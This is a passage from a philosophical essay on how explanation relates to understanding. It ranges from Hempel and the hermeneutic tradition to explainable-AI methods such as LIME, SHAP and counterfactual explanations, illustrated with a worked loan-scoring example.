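Later psychological research gives more reason to share Hempel's distrust of the feeling of understanding. In studies published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because they discovered how little they could explain. People were more overconfident about explanations than about facts, procedures or stories. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

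The feeling of understanding is unreliable, but this counts against understanding itself only if the two are the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Friedman replied to Hempel in 1974 that understanding could have a psychological side without being merely subjective. Knowledge also has a psychological side, since knowing something requires believing it, but few people conclude that knowledge is a matter of taste. Strevens shows how to separate the psychological part of understanding from the part that depends on the world. Some creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow every step of this account and feel that they understand the canyon, but they don't, because the account is false.

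Friedman also argued against the claim that objective understanding consists only in knowing a deductive-nomological explanation. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* recounts his argument that such explanations may give people good reason to expect an event without making them understand it. For example, anyone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the deduction doesn't help them understand why the pole is that tall.

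Jaegwon Kim, another critic of Hempel, argued that theories of explanation cannot leave understanding out because we want to explain things in order to understand them. This suggests at most that the purpose of explanations is understanding, and many explanations could still fail to achieve it. Similarly, people take medicine because they want to recover, but a medicine that fails to cure a patient is still a medicine.

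*Functional explaining* (Wilkenfeld 2014) defines explanations as the sorts of things that bring about understanding under the right circumstances and in the right way. On this view, an excellent lecture that an unprepared class fails to understand can still be an explanation, because the circumstances are wrong. Wilkenfeld thinks philosophers took so long to consider such a simple account because they had detailed theories of explanation but only crude ones of understanding, so defining explanation in terms of understanding risked reducing both to a feeling.

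Wilkenfeld's definition reverses Strevens's order. Strevens needs to know what makes an explanation correct before he can say who understands. If Wilkenfeld then defined explanation as whatever produces understanding in Strevens's sense, the two definitions would be circular. He avoids this because his account of understanding as compression does not mention explanation. But much still depends on what "under the right circumstances" covers. The record of every molecule in the baker's dough might produce understanding in a creature with a much larger mind than any human's. If those circumstances count, hardly anything that Craver regards as an explanation will fail to meet Wilkenfeld's definition. If they don't, Wilkenfeld has to say why human limits should determine what explains a flat loaf.

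Skow thinks that the whole idea is useless for testing theories of explanation. He distinguishes two things that philosophers could mean when they say that explanation produces understanding:

- Anyone who knows the answer to a why-question understands why. Skow says this is false, and the cases of the bystander and the student support him.
- When someone answers a why-question by performing the act of explaining, the audience always comes to understand. Skow says this is no help, because theories of explanation aim to tell us what makes something an answer to a why-question, and not what it takes to communicate the answer successfully.

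Wilkenfeld accepts neither of these claims. He holds that explanations produce understanding when conditions are right, and Potochnik similarly holds that they must be able to produce it. Skow's two options do not refute that position, but his doubt about usefulness applies to it as well. In the flagpole example, we reject the deduction from the shadow because it gives nobody an understanding of why the pole is so tall. But we apparently know this because we already know that the pole's height does not depend on its shadow. The judgement about understanding rests on a judgement about what explains the height, so it cannot be independent evidence.

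A theory of understanding that did not presuppose one of explanation could break this deadlock, and compression is a candidate. However, Wilkenfeld allows that in some contexts the main part of understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is grasping its role in starting the First World War. Someone who knows about the war can work out that the victim was important and that the killers were probably foreign, but the war is not why the assassination happened. Wilkenfeld is willing to grant that understanding *why* an event occurred may always require information about its causes. If so, the causes determine which answers are correct, and compression does not test them. Skow's conclusion therefore seems right about theories of what answers a why-question. It does not count against Potochnik's further claim that scientists need answers in a form people can use.

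### What people call an explanation

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what it is natural to say, and some researchers have tested what people do say. Jonathan Waskan and colleagues (2014), whose experiments Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo describe, gave people stories about a scientist who builds a model of what causes gamma-ray bursts in a distant galaxy. In one version, the scientist comes to understand the cause through the model. In another, nobody understands it yet, but a competent scientist who examined the model could. In the third, the model predicts well but is too complex for anyone to understand. People agreed more strongly that the model "constitutes an explanation" when the scientist had understood the cause than in either other version. Later experiments used longer stories that did not call the model an explanation, and both laypeople and scientists responded in the same way.

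Waskan and colleagues concluded that people treat actual understanding as necessary for an explanation. But Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo point out that in one of the stories, the scientist understands because he has spent a year on his simulations and found large-scale patterns in them. In the version without understanding, nobody has yet found such patterns. So participants may have been responding to the discovery of the patterns, and treating the scientist's understanding only as a sign of it.

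To avoid this problem, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo kept the explanation almost constant and varied something that should have no bearing on its quality. They relied on the philosopher Joshua Knobe's 2003 finding that people are more likely to say a businessman intentionally caused a side effect of his plan if it harms the environment than if it helps. Other researchers found the same asymmetry in judgements of whether he *knew* about the side effect. One account is that people learn more about someone's mind when he breaks a norm than when he complies with one. If judgements about whether somebody gave an explanation shift in the same way, that suggests they too depend on what people think is in someone's mind.

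In the stories, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company about a profitable new programme that will have a side effect. In some versions it will turn the company's "Gizmos" black, and the convention in the industry is to make them either lighter or darker than navy blue, so that black either breaks the convention or complies with it. Other versions concern carbon emissions and a moral norm. The vice-president briefly describes how the side effect will come about, and the chairman says that he cares only about profit. A first experiment, with 209 participants, confirmed that people credit the chairman with more understanding when the programme breaks a norm. In the second, 292 new participants rated several statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

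| Statement | Complies with the norm | Breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| The vice-president offered the chairman an explanation | 5.46 | 5.80 |
| The chairman understood why the side effect would occur | 4.66 | 5.30 |
| The chairman brought it about intentionally | 4.21 | 5.13 |
| A faulty recorder in the next room captured the description | 4.19 | 4.39 |

The statement about the recorder was included to check that breaking a norm did not raise every rating, and its ratings showed no statistically significant difference. A further analysis suggested that the norm affected judgements about explanation through judgements about understanding, and found no significant support for the reverse. In a third experiment, with 382 participants, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo stated in the story whether the people involved understood. The norm then no longer affected whether participants thought there had been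 an explanation.

These results are good evidence that people consider someone's understanding when they decide whether to call something an explanation, but weaker evidence that they require it. The explanation ratings differ by about a third of a point. More importantly, when black Gizmos complied with the convention, participants gave an average of 5.64 to the claim that the vice-president had offered an explanation, but only 4.30, barely above the midpoint, to the claim that the chairman understood. Many must have been fairly confident about the explanation but unsure about the understanding. Participants also credited the chairman with about a point more understanding in the moral stories than in the conventional ones, yet they were slightly less inclined to say that the vice-president had explained. The stories differ in other ways, but the pattern shows that judgements about explanation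 do not simply follow judgements about understanding.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo argue that such findings matter whether a theory of explanation is meant to capture the ordinary concept or improve on it. In the first case, the findings are evidence for or against the theory, and in the second, they can alert philosophers to biases in their own intuitions. But the statements in the second experiment were about whether one person had offered another an explanation. In a follow-up with 1,253 participants, about half rated whether what the vice-president said "amounted to" an explanation. The effect of the norm was much the same, but the question was still about something a speaker said. Skow could accept all of these results, because he already distinguishes the act of explaining from the answer it conveys. Craver could too, because on his view the undissolved salt in the beaker has an explanation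 whether or not anybody gives one. The experiments by Waskan and colleagues come closer to challenging Craver, because they were about a model and not a conversation. Even if most participants disagreed with him, that could show that he uses the word "explanation" in an unusual way, but not that the undissolved salt has no cause until someone understands it.

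## How hermeneutics relates explaining to understanding

Hermeneutics began as rules for interpreting difficult texts, above all the Bible. In the nineteenth century, German scholars extended it to history and human life, and they had to say how their work differed from that of physicists and chemists. A common answer was that scientists explain and historians understand. Later philosophers and sociologists disagreed about whether this is true and, if scholars need both explanation and understanding, which has to come first.

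### Dilthey's separation

Wilhelm Dilthey at first hoped that the study of human life would arrive at laws, as physics had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he was still proposing laws of the poetic imagination in 1887. He set out a different view in *Ideas Concerning a Descriptive and Analytic Psychology* (1894; English translation 1977), where he defines an explanatory science as one that brings a whole domain under a system of causes built from a few well-defined elements. His model for such a science was atomic physics, in which physicists supposed that unseen atoms existed and derived observable events from them. Some psychologists were trying to do the same with the mind, by supposing simple impressions and combining them into thoughts and emotions.

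Dilthey thought this was the wrong place for psychology to begin, because people experience the connections in their own mental life and don't have to guess at them as a physicist does with connections in nature. In a later study he describes looking through his files and worrying about the unfinished manuscripts in them. He needs no hypothesis to connect the worry with the manuscripts, because he experiences it as a worry about them. A psychologist can describe and analyse such connections without supposing any hidden elements. In 1894 Dilthey wrote that we explain with the intellect alone but understand with all the powers of the mind, including feeling and will.

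The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus objected that Dilthey's psychology relied on hypotheses too. Dilthey answered that he had never meant to ban them from psychology, only to keep them out of its foundations. He also thought there might be causal laws of economic growth or scientific progress, though not of history as a whole. So *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* is not entirely fair to him when it argues that his approach sets explanation against understanding and leaves social scientists with nothing to do except imagine themselves into another way of life and describe it. The criticism is truer of some later writers, who held that one can interpret a people's concepts only within its own way of life.

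A more serious difficulty is that people can be wrong about the connections they experience. A man may blame his low mood on his manuscripts when he is coming down with flu. The problem is worse with other people, whose experience we don't share. Dilthey had accepted part of this by 1900, when he argued in "The Rise of Hermeneutics" that people do not know even themselves by looking inward, and have to interpret their own words and actions much as others would. But if understanding starts from outward signs, an interpreter can misread them and needs a way to check her reading.

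### Weber's woodcutter

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined the field as a science that interprets social action in order to explain its course and effects causally. He distinguished two kinds of understanding. Anyone who sees a man swinging an axe at a log understands directly that he is chopping wood. Understanding why he is chopping it, which Weber calls explanatory understanding, requires knowing his motive. The man may be working for a wage, stocking up on firewood for himself, enjoying the exercise or working off a fit of rage. The motive places the act in a wider context in which it makes sense, and Weber says we can treat this understanding as an explanation of what the man does.

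The observer doesn't need to have felt the same way. Weber repeats the saying that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar. But he regards even the clearest interpretation as only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" about the cause, for three reasons. People may hide their real motives even from themselves. Two people may do the same thing for very different reasons. And when someone has conflicting motives, an observer usually cannot tell which is stronger until the person acts.

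A correct explanation of an action therefore has to meet two standards. It is adequate on the level of meaning if the motive and the action fit together in a way we recognise as typical. It is causally adequate if experience shows that people in such a situation will probably act this way. Weber gives the example of a sum. The rules of arithmetic determine the correct answer, but only experience shows how often people will get it right and which mistakes they tend to make. In the woodcutter's case, it makes sense that a poor man would chop wood for money. To show that money is why he chops, we would have to compare cases that differ only in pay and find that men like him mostly stop when they aren't paid.

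Weber's best example of a successful interpretation is Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people will sensibly spend the one with less and keep the other. Statistics confirm that the better coins disappear from circulation. People knew this before anyone had formulated the law, but Weber says that without the interpretation they would not have understood it. He thinks that measuring a regularity, however precisely, is not enough to make it comprehensible.

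Historians can rarely do as well. The historian Eduard Meyer argued that Western culture owed its character partly to the Greek victories over Persia at Marathon, Salamis and Plataea. Nobody can rerun the battles, so historians can only look at how the Persians behaved in places they did conquer, such as Egypt and Jerusalem. Weber admits that this leaves the theory partly unverified.

The two standards apply only where there is a meaning to understand. Weber says we do not understand how cells behave, and can only observe regularities and generalise from them. Sociologists achieve more because they can also understand the people in a society, but this understanding makes their results more hypothetical and fragmentary.

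### Abel's objection

In "The Operation Called *Verstehen*" (1948), the American sociologist Theodore Abel asked what this understanding contributes to knowledge. In one of his examples, the temperature suddenly drops, and a man leaves his desk, chops some wood and lights a fire. His neighbour, watching through the window, concludes that he felt cold. According to Abel, the neighbour imagines how the drop in temperature would feel, takes the fire to be a way of getting warm, and links the two with a maxim from his own experience, that people who feel cold try to get warm. This explanation is plausible, but the neighbour's reasoning doesn't rule out that the man may have lit the fire for some other reason. Abel concluded that *Verstehen* is a source of hunches and makes unfamiliar behaviour less puzzling, but cannot verify anything.

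The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two further objections from critics of this period. The first is that people easily project their own concerns onto others. The second is that even an observer who relived someone's experiences might not be able to explain them, since people often cannot explain their own experiences.

Weber could accept nearly all of this, because he had already said that an interpretation is a hypothesis and needs checking against what people do. But Abel counts only the tested generalisation as knowledge, whereas Weber thinks that the insight that suggested it is also part of what the sociologist knows. On his view, someone who had only a table showing that fires follow cold days would lack the neighbour's insight.

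Abel's critics also replied that researchers need to understand people before they have anything to test. Suppose a political scientist wants to explain why turnout is low in a remote district. To count votes, she must know which of the things people do there are votes. Raising a hand at a meeting may be a vote, a greeting or a request to speak. Charles Taylor and others argued that the participants' own concepts determine what the action is, and that researchers who use their own categories instead will misdescribe what they want to explain. Peter Winch added that one such concept can seldom be learned without learning others. To know what a medieval knight was doing when he prayed, a historian may also have to know what he meant by honour and salvation.

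This reply works, but it supports less than Dilthey wanted. It shows that understanding what people are doing comes before explaining why they do it. Abel doesn't mention this understanding in his example because it is so easy, but he could not have described a man chopping firewood without it. The reply doesn't show that the neighbour is right about the man's motive. The neighbour still needs the kind of evidence Abel asked for to show that.

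### Whether reasons are causes

Weber assumed that a motive could also be a cause. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright denied this in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). He thought that we explain an action by fitting it into a pattern of practical reasoning. For the woodcutter it might be:

> He intends to heat the house tonight.
> He believes that he cannot heat it unless he chops some wood.
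> Therefore, he sets himself to chop some wood.

This resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's model, but it contains no law. Von Wright also thought that the parts of the reasoning were too closely connected for the intention to be a cause. We can find out that an iron bar stood in moist air without checking whether it rusted. But we find out what the woodcutter intends largely from what he does, and we use that intention to recognise his movements as chopping firewood rather than exercise. The reasoning makes sense of an action once someone has performed it, but von Wright conceded that it does not let anyone predict an action with certainty. He imagined a man who has resolved to kill a tyrant and stands before him with a loaded gun. Nothing prevents the man from shooting, yet he doesn't shoot.

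The best-known case for the other side is Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which argued against earlier philosophers with views similar to von Wright's. Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the woodcutter needs firewood and is also furious with his brother. Either motive would make sense of the chopping, but if he chopped the wood only because he was furious, he did not act on his need for firewood. Davidson thought the obvious way to describe this difference is to say that the anger caused the chopping and the need for firewood did not. Someone who keeps to von Wright's pattern has to account for the difference in another way, perhaps by asking what the man would have done if he had been calm, and that sounds very much like a question about causes.

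Davidson also answered the argument that intentions and actions are too closely connected to be cause and effect. He argued that whether one event causes another doesn't depend on how we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the event it refers to, perhaps a dropped match, still caused the fire. He agreed with von Wright that no strict law connects reasons with actions, but he thought the same events must fall under a law when described in some other way, for example neurologically. The person giving the explanation need not know that law.

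But causation is not enough either, as Davidson later showed. A climber holding another man on a rope realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the man falls. His wish to be safe and his belief about the rope caused the fall, but he did not let go on purpose. A reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is. His view is therefore close to Weber's, since the reason has to both make sense of the action and cause it.

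The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur preferred to treat the difference between motives and causes as one of degree, placing them at opposite ends of a scale, according to Turoldo's *Lo stile ermeneutico di Paul Ricœur* (2018). A chess player's reasons for her moves lie near one end. The unconscious drives described by Freud lie near the other, where they resemble physical causes. Most human action falls in between. The scale describes something real, but it conflates how rational a motive is with whether it causes anything. If Davidson is right, the chess player's plan causes her to move the bishop just as much as a repressed wish causes a slip of the tongue.

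### Heidegger, Gadamer and the hermeneutic circle

From Dilthey to Davidson, all these writers treat understanding as something a person may or may not achieve. Martin Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), thought that people are always understanding, simply by finding their way about in the world. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from Samantha Matherne, someone who is handed a martini sees straight away that she could sip it, stir it or throw it at somebody. If she takes it as a drink to sip, she picks out one of these possibilities, which Heidegger calls interpretation. Interpretation develops the understanding she already had, rather than adding a meaning to a bare object.

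If this is right, every explanation starts from some prior understanding. A person who asks why the man is chopping wood has already recognized an axe, a log and a piece of work. But understanding in Heidegger's sense can be inaccurate, and an explanation can correct it. Grimm points out that most people would think it impossible for a baseball to pass through a table, and that quantum physics might teach them otherwise.

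Hans-Georg Gadamer, who had studied with Heidegger, worked out what this means for reading in *Truth and Method* (1960). He thought that historians cannot leave their own outlook behind and relive an author's experience, as the early Dilthey had hoped they could. A reader always brings preconceptions from her upbringing, her teachers and other books. Liu (2024), in *On Scientific Explanation and Understanding*, stresses that for Gadamer these preconceptions make reading possible, even though many turn out to be mistaken. Gadamer calls everything someone can see from her standpoint her horizon. When she understands an unfamiliar text, its claims become part of her horizon, so she can relate them to what she already thinks and accept or reject them.

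The hermeneutic circle is the problem that a reader can understand the parts of a text only from the whole, and the whole only from its parts, so it seems she could never begin. Suppose a letter opens with "The bank gave way last night." The reader knows that the writer has money troubles, so she assumes a lender has agreed to a loan. In the next sentence, the writer says there is water in the lower field. The reader now sees that the letter is about a flood, and rereads "bank" as the bank of a river. She used a guess about the whole letter to read its first sentence, then used the second sentence to replace the guess.

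The circle isn't vicious, because she can start with a provisional idea of what the whole letter means, and the parts can conflict with that idea. It would be vicious if she had to be certain of the whole before she could read any part. An argument that includes its conclusion among its premises can never count against that conclusion, but the water in the field did count against the loan reading.

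This doesn't guarantee that the reader will reach the right interpretation. If the letter had stopped after one sentence, both readings would have been coherent, and even a long text may allow several. Gadamer asks readers to be open to the possibility that the text is right and they are wrong. That is good advice, but a reader can follow it sincerely and still see only what she expects. Ricoeur found roughly this weakness in Gadamer and thought that explanation could remedy it.

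### Ricoeur and the Oedipus myth

According to Turoldo, Gadamer saw the detached attitude of the sciences as a kind of decline that breaks our connection with what we want to know about. Ricoeur thought this view forced readers to choose between truth and method. (*Understanding and Explanation* (1986), a doctoral dissertation on the dispute, defends Gadamer on the grounds that he wanted to limit the role of method, not reject it.) Ricoeur argued that distance can help. A written text outlives the situation it was written in, and its readers cannot ask the author what he meant, but they can take the text apart and study how it works. His motto was to explain more in order to understand better.

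Ricoeur shows how explaining relates to understanding in his essay "What Is a Text?", in *Hermeneutics and the Human Sciences*. He uses Lévi-Strauss's analysis of the Oedipus myth from "The Structural Study of Myth" (1955). The first step is an ordinary reading, in which the reader follows the story of a man who kills a stranger, marries a queen and discovers that they were his father and his mother.

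The second step is structural explanation. Claude Lévi-Strauss, an anthropologist, treated a myth much as linguists treat a language, as a set of elements that get their meaning from how they contrast with one another. He broke the story of Oedipus and his family into short episodes, ignored the order in which they happen, and sorted them into four groups:

| Family ties valued too highly | Family ties valued too little | Monsters killed | Names that suggest trouble walking |
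|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmus searches for his sister Europa | The Spartoi, men grown from a dragon's teeth, kill one another | Cadmus kills the dragon | Labdacus, grandfather of Oedipus ("lame") |
| Oedipus marries his mother, Jocasta | Oedipus kills his father, Laius | Oedipus defeats the Sphinx | Laius ("left-sided") |
| Antigone buries her brother Polynices although the king forbids it | Eteocles kills his brother Polynices | | Oedipus ("swollen foot") |

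The first two groups are opposites. Lévi-Strauss thought that the other two were as well. The monsters belong to the earth, so killing them denies that human beings came from the earth. In many myths, people who have just emerged from the ground cannot walk properly, so the names affirm it. His result is a proportion:

> overvaluing family ties : undervaluing them = escaping an origin in the earth : failing to escape it

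On this analysis, the myth deals with a conflict between an old belief that humans grew out of the ground and the knowledge that each of us has two parents. The analysis explains the myth by showing how the myth's parts depend on one another. This isn't a causal explanation, which would cover who invented the myth or why it spread. Ricoeur thought this was important because it meant that interpreters had taken the method from the study of language, not from physics. He says that at this stage we have explained the myth but have not yet interpreted it.

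In the third step, appropriation, the reader takes up for herself the question that the analysis has uncovered. She began with a story about an unlucky king and now finds that it concerns where people, including her, come from. Ricoeur thinks she ends up understanding herself better, or at least differently.

Ricoeur also argues that the second step could not stand alone, because being born from one and being born from two conflict only for someone who wonders where human beings come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Ricoeur*, he objected more generally that the structuralists always presupposed the surface meaning they were trying to explain away. He therefore claims, in a passage quoted in the University of Victoria's *Dialectic of Understanding and Explaining*, that understanding "precedes, accompanies, concludes, and thus envelops explanation".

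### Whether explaining more means understanding better

Someone who has studied the table can say how Antigone's disobedience relates to Oedipus's marriage, and why there might be so much lameness in one family. But the table leaves out the order of events and who knew what. Oedipus did not know that Jocasta was his mother, and most readers would say that anyone who misses this does not understand the story. So the analysis improves a reader's understanding of the myth only if she adds it to the first reading. Ricoeur would agree, since he requires both the analysis and the first reading.

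His motto is harder to defend when he relies on structural explanation to give interpretation some objectivity. Lévi-Strauss had to decide that Antigone's burial of her brother shows too much family feeling before he could put it in the first column. A reader who thinks that burying a brother is an ordinary duty, and the king's ban an outrage, would put the burial somewhere else or leave it out. The sorting therefore depends on the kind of preconception that structural explanation was supposed to limit.

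Lévi-Strauss could reply that a myth consists of all its versions, and that other versions can test the analysis. But he counts Freud's use of the story as one of the versions, because Freud too is asking how one person can be born from two. If a twentieth-century theory can count as a version of a Greek myth, it is hard to imagine a story about parents and children that would count against the analysis. The table is in the same position as the neighbour's hunch about the fire, except that we know what evidence would test the hunch.

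Ricoeur himself raised another objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that the structures structuralists described were static, and that structuralists could not say how one structure changes into another or produces the surface meaning. Yet his own three steps are supposed to take the reader from the structure to a richer meaning. *Understanding and Explanation* concludes that the approach has some promise, but that structuralism would need a major reformulation before it could serve Ricoeur's purposes.

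The table is still useful because it sets out the interpreter's decisions so that others can dispute them one at a time, which is difficult with a general impression of a story, but it cannot prove an interpretation. The motto is more convincing for other kinds of explanation. A reader who learns that Laius had his baby son's ankles pierced will see why the name Oedipus means "swollen foot". A reader who learns what the Greeks believed would happen to the unburied dead will better understand why Antigone risked her life. Both explanations rely on facts about the story or Greek beliefs that a historian can check.

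### The four dependences

Few of these writers explicitly asked the four questions about dependence, so their answers in the table below are partly inferred. "For actions" means the answer does not extend to events in nature.

| | Does understanding require an explanation? | Is having an explanation enough? | Must an explanation be able to produce understanding? | Must the explainer understand? |
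|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilthey (1894) | Not for mental life | No | No | Yes, for mental life |
| Weber | Yes, for motives | No, if it only gives a regularity | Yes, for actions | Yes, for actions |
| Abel | Yes, if it is to be knowledge | Yes, if tests support it | No | No |
| Von Wright | Yes, for why someone acted | Yes, if it gives the intention | Yes, for actions | Yes, for actions |
| Davidson | Yes, for why someone acted | Only if it gives the reason that was the cause | Yes, for actions | Yes, for actions |
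| Heidegger and Gadamer | No | No | No clear answer | Yes |
| Ricoeur | Not at first, but better understanding does | No | No, but it is of little use otherwise | Yes |

The answers in the first column conflict less than they seem to. When Heidegger and Gadamer say that understanding comes first, they mean seeing what something is or what a sentence means. Strevens claims that understanding why something is so requires a correct explanation. Weber and Davidson can accept this, because they think that knowing a person's motive is having an explanation. Even Dilthey, when he worries about his manuscripts, grasps what he is worried about, and Strevens could call this an explanation that Dilthey has not needed to put into words.

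The last column shows a larger difference from the philosophy of science, where few people have argued that an explainer must understand. Almost everyone in the hermeneutic tradition assumes this, because a person has to identify an action or a text before explaining it.

Liu argues that the same holds in natural science. Strictly speaking, he says, a person explains the tides by using Newton's law, rather than the law explaining them, and to do so she must know what its concepts mean and how the tides fall under them. Explaining something means showing where it belongs in the network of concepts a scientific community shares, which Liu, following Kuhn, calls a paradigm. A paradigm works like one of Gadamer's horizons. Physicists must know roughly what they are looking for before they can build an experiment to measure it, and if the results don't fit, they must revise either their reading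 of the data or, occasionally, the paradigm. A follower of Einstein who wants to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case has to reinterpret Newton's ideas of space and time, much as a reader reinterprets an old text.

Liu says that a scientist can explain only what she already understands, but also that she understands a new phenomenon only when she has found an explanation of it. These claims need not form a vicious circle, because the scientist starts by understanding a theory and its concepts and ends by understanding why the phenomenon occurs. Liu himself describes the search for an explanation as part of the process of coming to understand.

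He is less persuasive when he uses understanding to define explanation. He keeps Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement of a valid deduction from laws, and adds that the argument must be convincing. He means this to exclude the deduction of a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow. But he rejects that deduction because we can change the shadow by changing the pole, and not the other way round. That reason resembles Woodward's account of causes, as he acknowledges, and doesn't depend on any idea of understanding.

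Interpreting experiments and interpreting texts both involve a circle of guess and revision, which undermines the idea that only the humanities interpret. But this similarity doesn't remove Weber's contrast between people and cells. Physicists interpret measurements with their own concepts, and planets have no concepts that physicists could get wrong. A political scientist who counts raised hands as votes can also misunderstand the people in the room, who know whether they were voting.

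## What an explanation of a machine-learning model explains

Engineers who want to explain a loan model study it much as astronomers study a planet. They ask what a low score depended on, not what the model meant by it. But "explaining a model" covers several tasks. In *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI stands for "explainable AI"), Páez separates explaining a single output, such as one person's refusal, from explaining the whole function that the trained model computes. Some researchers instead want to know which internal steps the model goes through to compute that function. An explanation can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others.

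### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this model:

> f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

Here x₁ is the applicant's income in tens of thousands of pounds, and x₂ is the number of years she has spent in her current job. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 8. An applicant who earns £20,000 and has been in her job for three years is at the point (2, 3). She scores 6, so the bank refuses her. This model is simple enough to understand without help, so we can easily check each explanation against how it actually works. A real lender's model might have hundreds of inputs and no readable formula. The three methods below would still work on it, because they only require someone to enter applicants' details and read the scores.

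A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a single case. LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, produces a surrogate by making many slightly altered copies of the applicant and running the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, in which each feature adds a fixed number of points per unit, and gives most weight to the copies that resemble her most. If the copies spread evenly around her, the result is:

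> 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6

This formula gives her the correct score of 6. For someone in her position, an extra £10,000 of income adds 3 points, because the model multiplies income by her three years. An extra year adds 2 points.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A method called SHAP applies them to the inputs of a model. It needs a baseline, which here can be an imaginary applicant with no income and no time in the job, who scores 0. The method divides the difference between 0 and 6 between the two features. How much each feature contributes depends on the order in which we add them. If we add her income first, the score stays at 0, because 2 × 0 = 0, and her three years then raise it to 6. If we add her years first, they contribute nothing and her income contributes 6. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

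> Income: ½ × [f(2, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ × [f(2, 3) − f(0, 3)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3
> Years: ½ × [f(0, 3) − f(0, 0)] + ½ × [f(2, 3) − f(2, 0)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. With three years in her job, the applicant would have reached 8 on an income of about £26,700 (x₁ = 2.67). On her present income, she would have needed four years (x₂ = 4). Other combinations, such as £25,000 and 3.2 years, would also have been enough, so somebody has to choose which changes to tell her about.

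The two methods give different numbers here, but all of them are correct because the methods measure different things. The surrogate gives income the larger number, 3 against 2, while the Shapley values are equal. The surrogate's numbers describe how much one more unit of each feature would add to the score, so they depend on the units. If the bank counted income in thousands, the 3 would become 0.3. The Shapley values divide the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a chosen baseline, so they depend on the baseline. If we change the baseline to an applicant with £10,000 and one year, who scores 1, the Shapley values become 2 for income and 3 for years. Critics often complain that such methods disagree, but these numbers would conflict only if someone presented each of them as *the* importance of income. No single number can be that when a model multiplies two features,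 because neither feature has a separate share of the score.

### Whether a false model can explain

A more serious complaint is that surrogates are false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019, in a passage that Páez quotes, that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make it unnecessary. The loan surrogate is wrong in this sense, and we can calculate by how much:

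> x₁x₂ − (3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6) = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3)

If only her income or only her years change, one of the brackets is zero, and so is the error. If both change, the surrogate is out by the product of the two changes:

| Income | Years in job | Model | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| £26,700 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| £20,000 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| £25,000 | 3.2 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
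| £40,000 | 1 | 4 | 8 | −4 |

Someone who earns £40,000 but started her job a year ago would expect a loan if she relied on the surrogate, but the bank would refuse her.

Rudin's argument applies to a surrogate that stands in for the whole model, but not to every statement about a model. The statement that the applicant would have got the loan with a fourth year in her job is true, even though it describes only a small part of the model's behavior.

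The usual defence of surrogates is that science is full of useful falsehoods, or idealisations. Strevens argues that an idealised explanation is correct if the factors it leaves out or distorts make no difference to the thing it explains. For example, physicists explain Boyle's law, which says that doubling the pressure on a gas at constant temperature halves its volume, with a model in which the molecules exert no long-range forces on one another. Real molecules do exert such forces, but according to Strevens, physicists who set them to zero are really claiming that they make no difference to whether the law approximately holds, and this claim is true. Economists who assume perfectly rational people are likewise claiming that irrationality makes no difference to whatever they are explaining, which he thinks is often far from obvious.

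The philosopher Will Fleisher used ideas of this kind in 2022 to defend LIME and similar methods, as Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs*. He argued that they simplify the model, flag the features that make a difference and focus on one of the causal patterns behind a decision. For example, LIME's developers applied it to a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, and it picked out the snow in the background and left out the animals. If the animals made no difference to the label, leaving them out is no more a mistake than leaving out the forces between molecules.

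By Strevens's test, the loan surrogate is correct for some questions and incorrect for others. It leaves out the fact that the model multiplies income by years. This omission makes no difference if the applicant wants to know whether a fourth year would have been enough, but it makes the difference between approval and refusal if someone on £40,000 in her first year wants to know whether to apply. The surrogate also can't explain why £10,000 is worth exactly 3 points to the original applicant, because that follows from multiplying her income by her three years.

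*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* calls Strevens's approach the standard view. On this view, modellers justify a distortion by showing that it affects only features irrelevant to what they want to explain. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* objects that idealised models typically misrepresent most features of their targets, and do not divide into an accurate part that explains and a harmless false part. The loan surrogate does divide this way, into a formula that is right about single changes and a separate error, because LIME's copies are spread evenly around the applicant. Suppose LIME had used only four equally weighted copies, combining incomes of £20,000 or £40,000 with three or five years in the job. The best-fitting formula would be 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 12, which overstates each feature's effect on her score and gets the score itself wrong, at 5. Leaving out the multiplication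 has distorted every number in this formula, so no part of it is accurate.

*Models Don't Decompose That Way* defends thoroughly distorted models on another ground, that they let scientists use mathematical techniques to get the information they want. This defence works only if the information is correct, but the applicant was wrongly led to expect 4 points for another £10,000.

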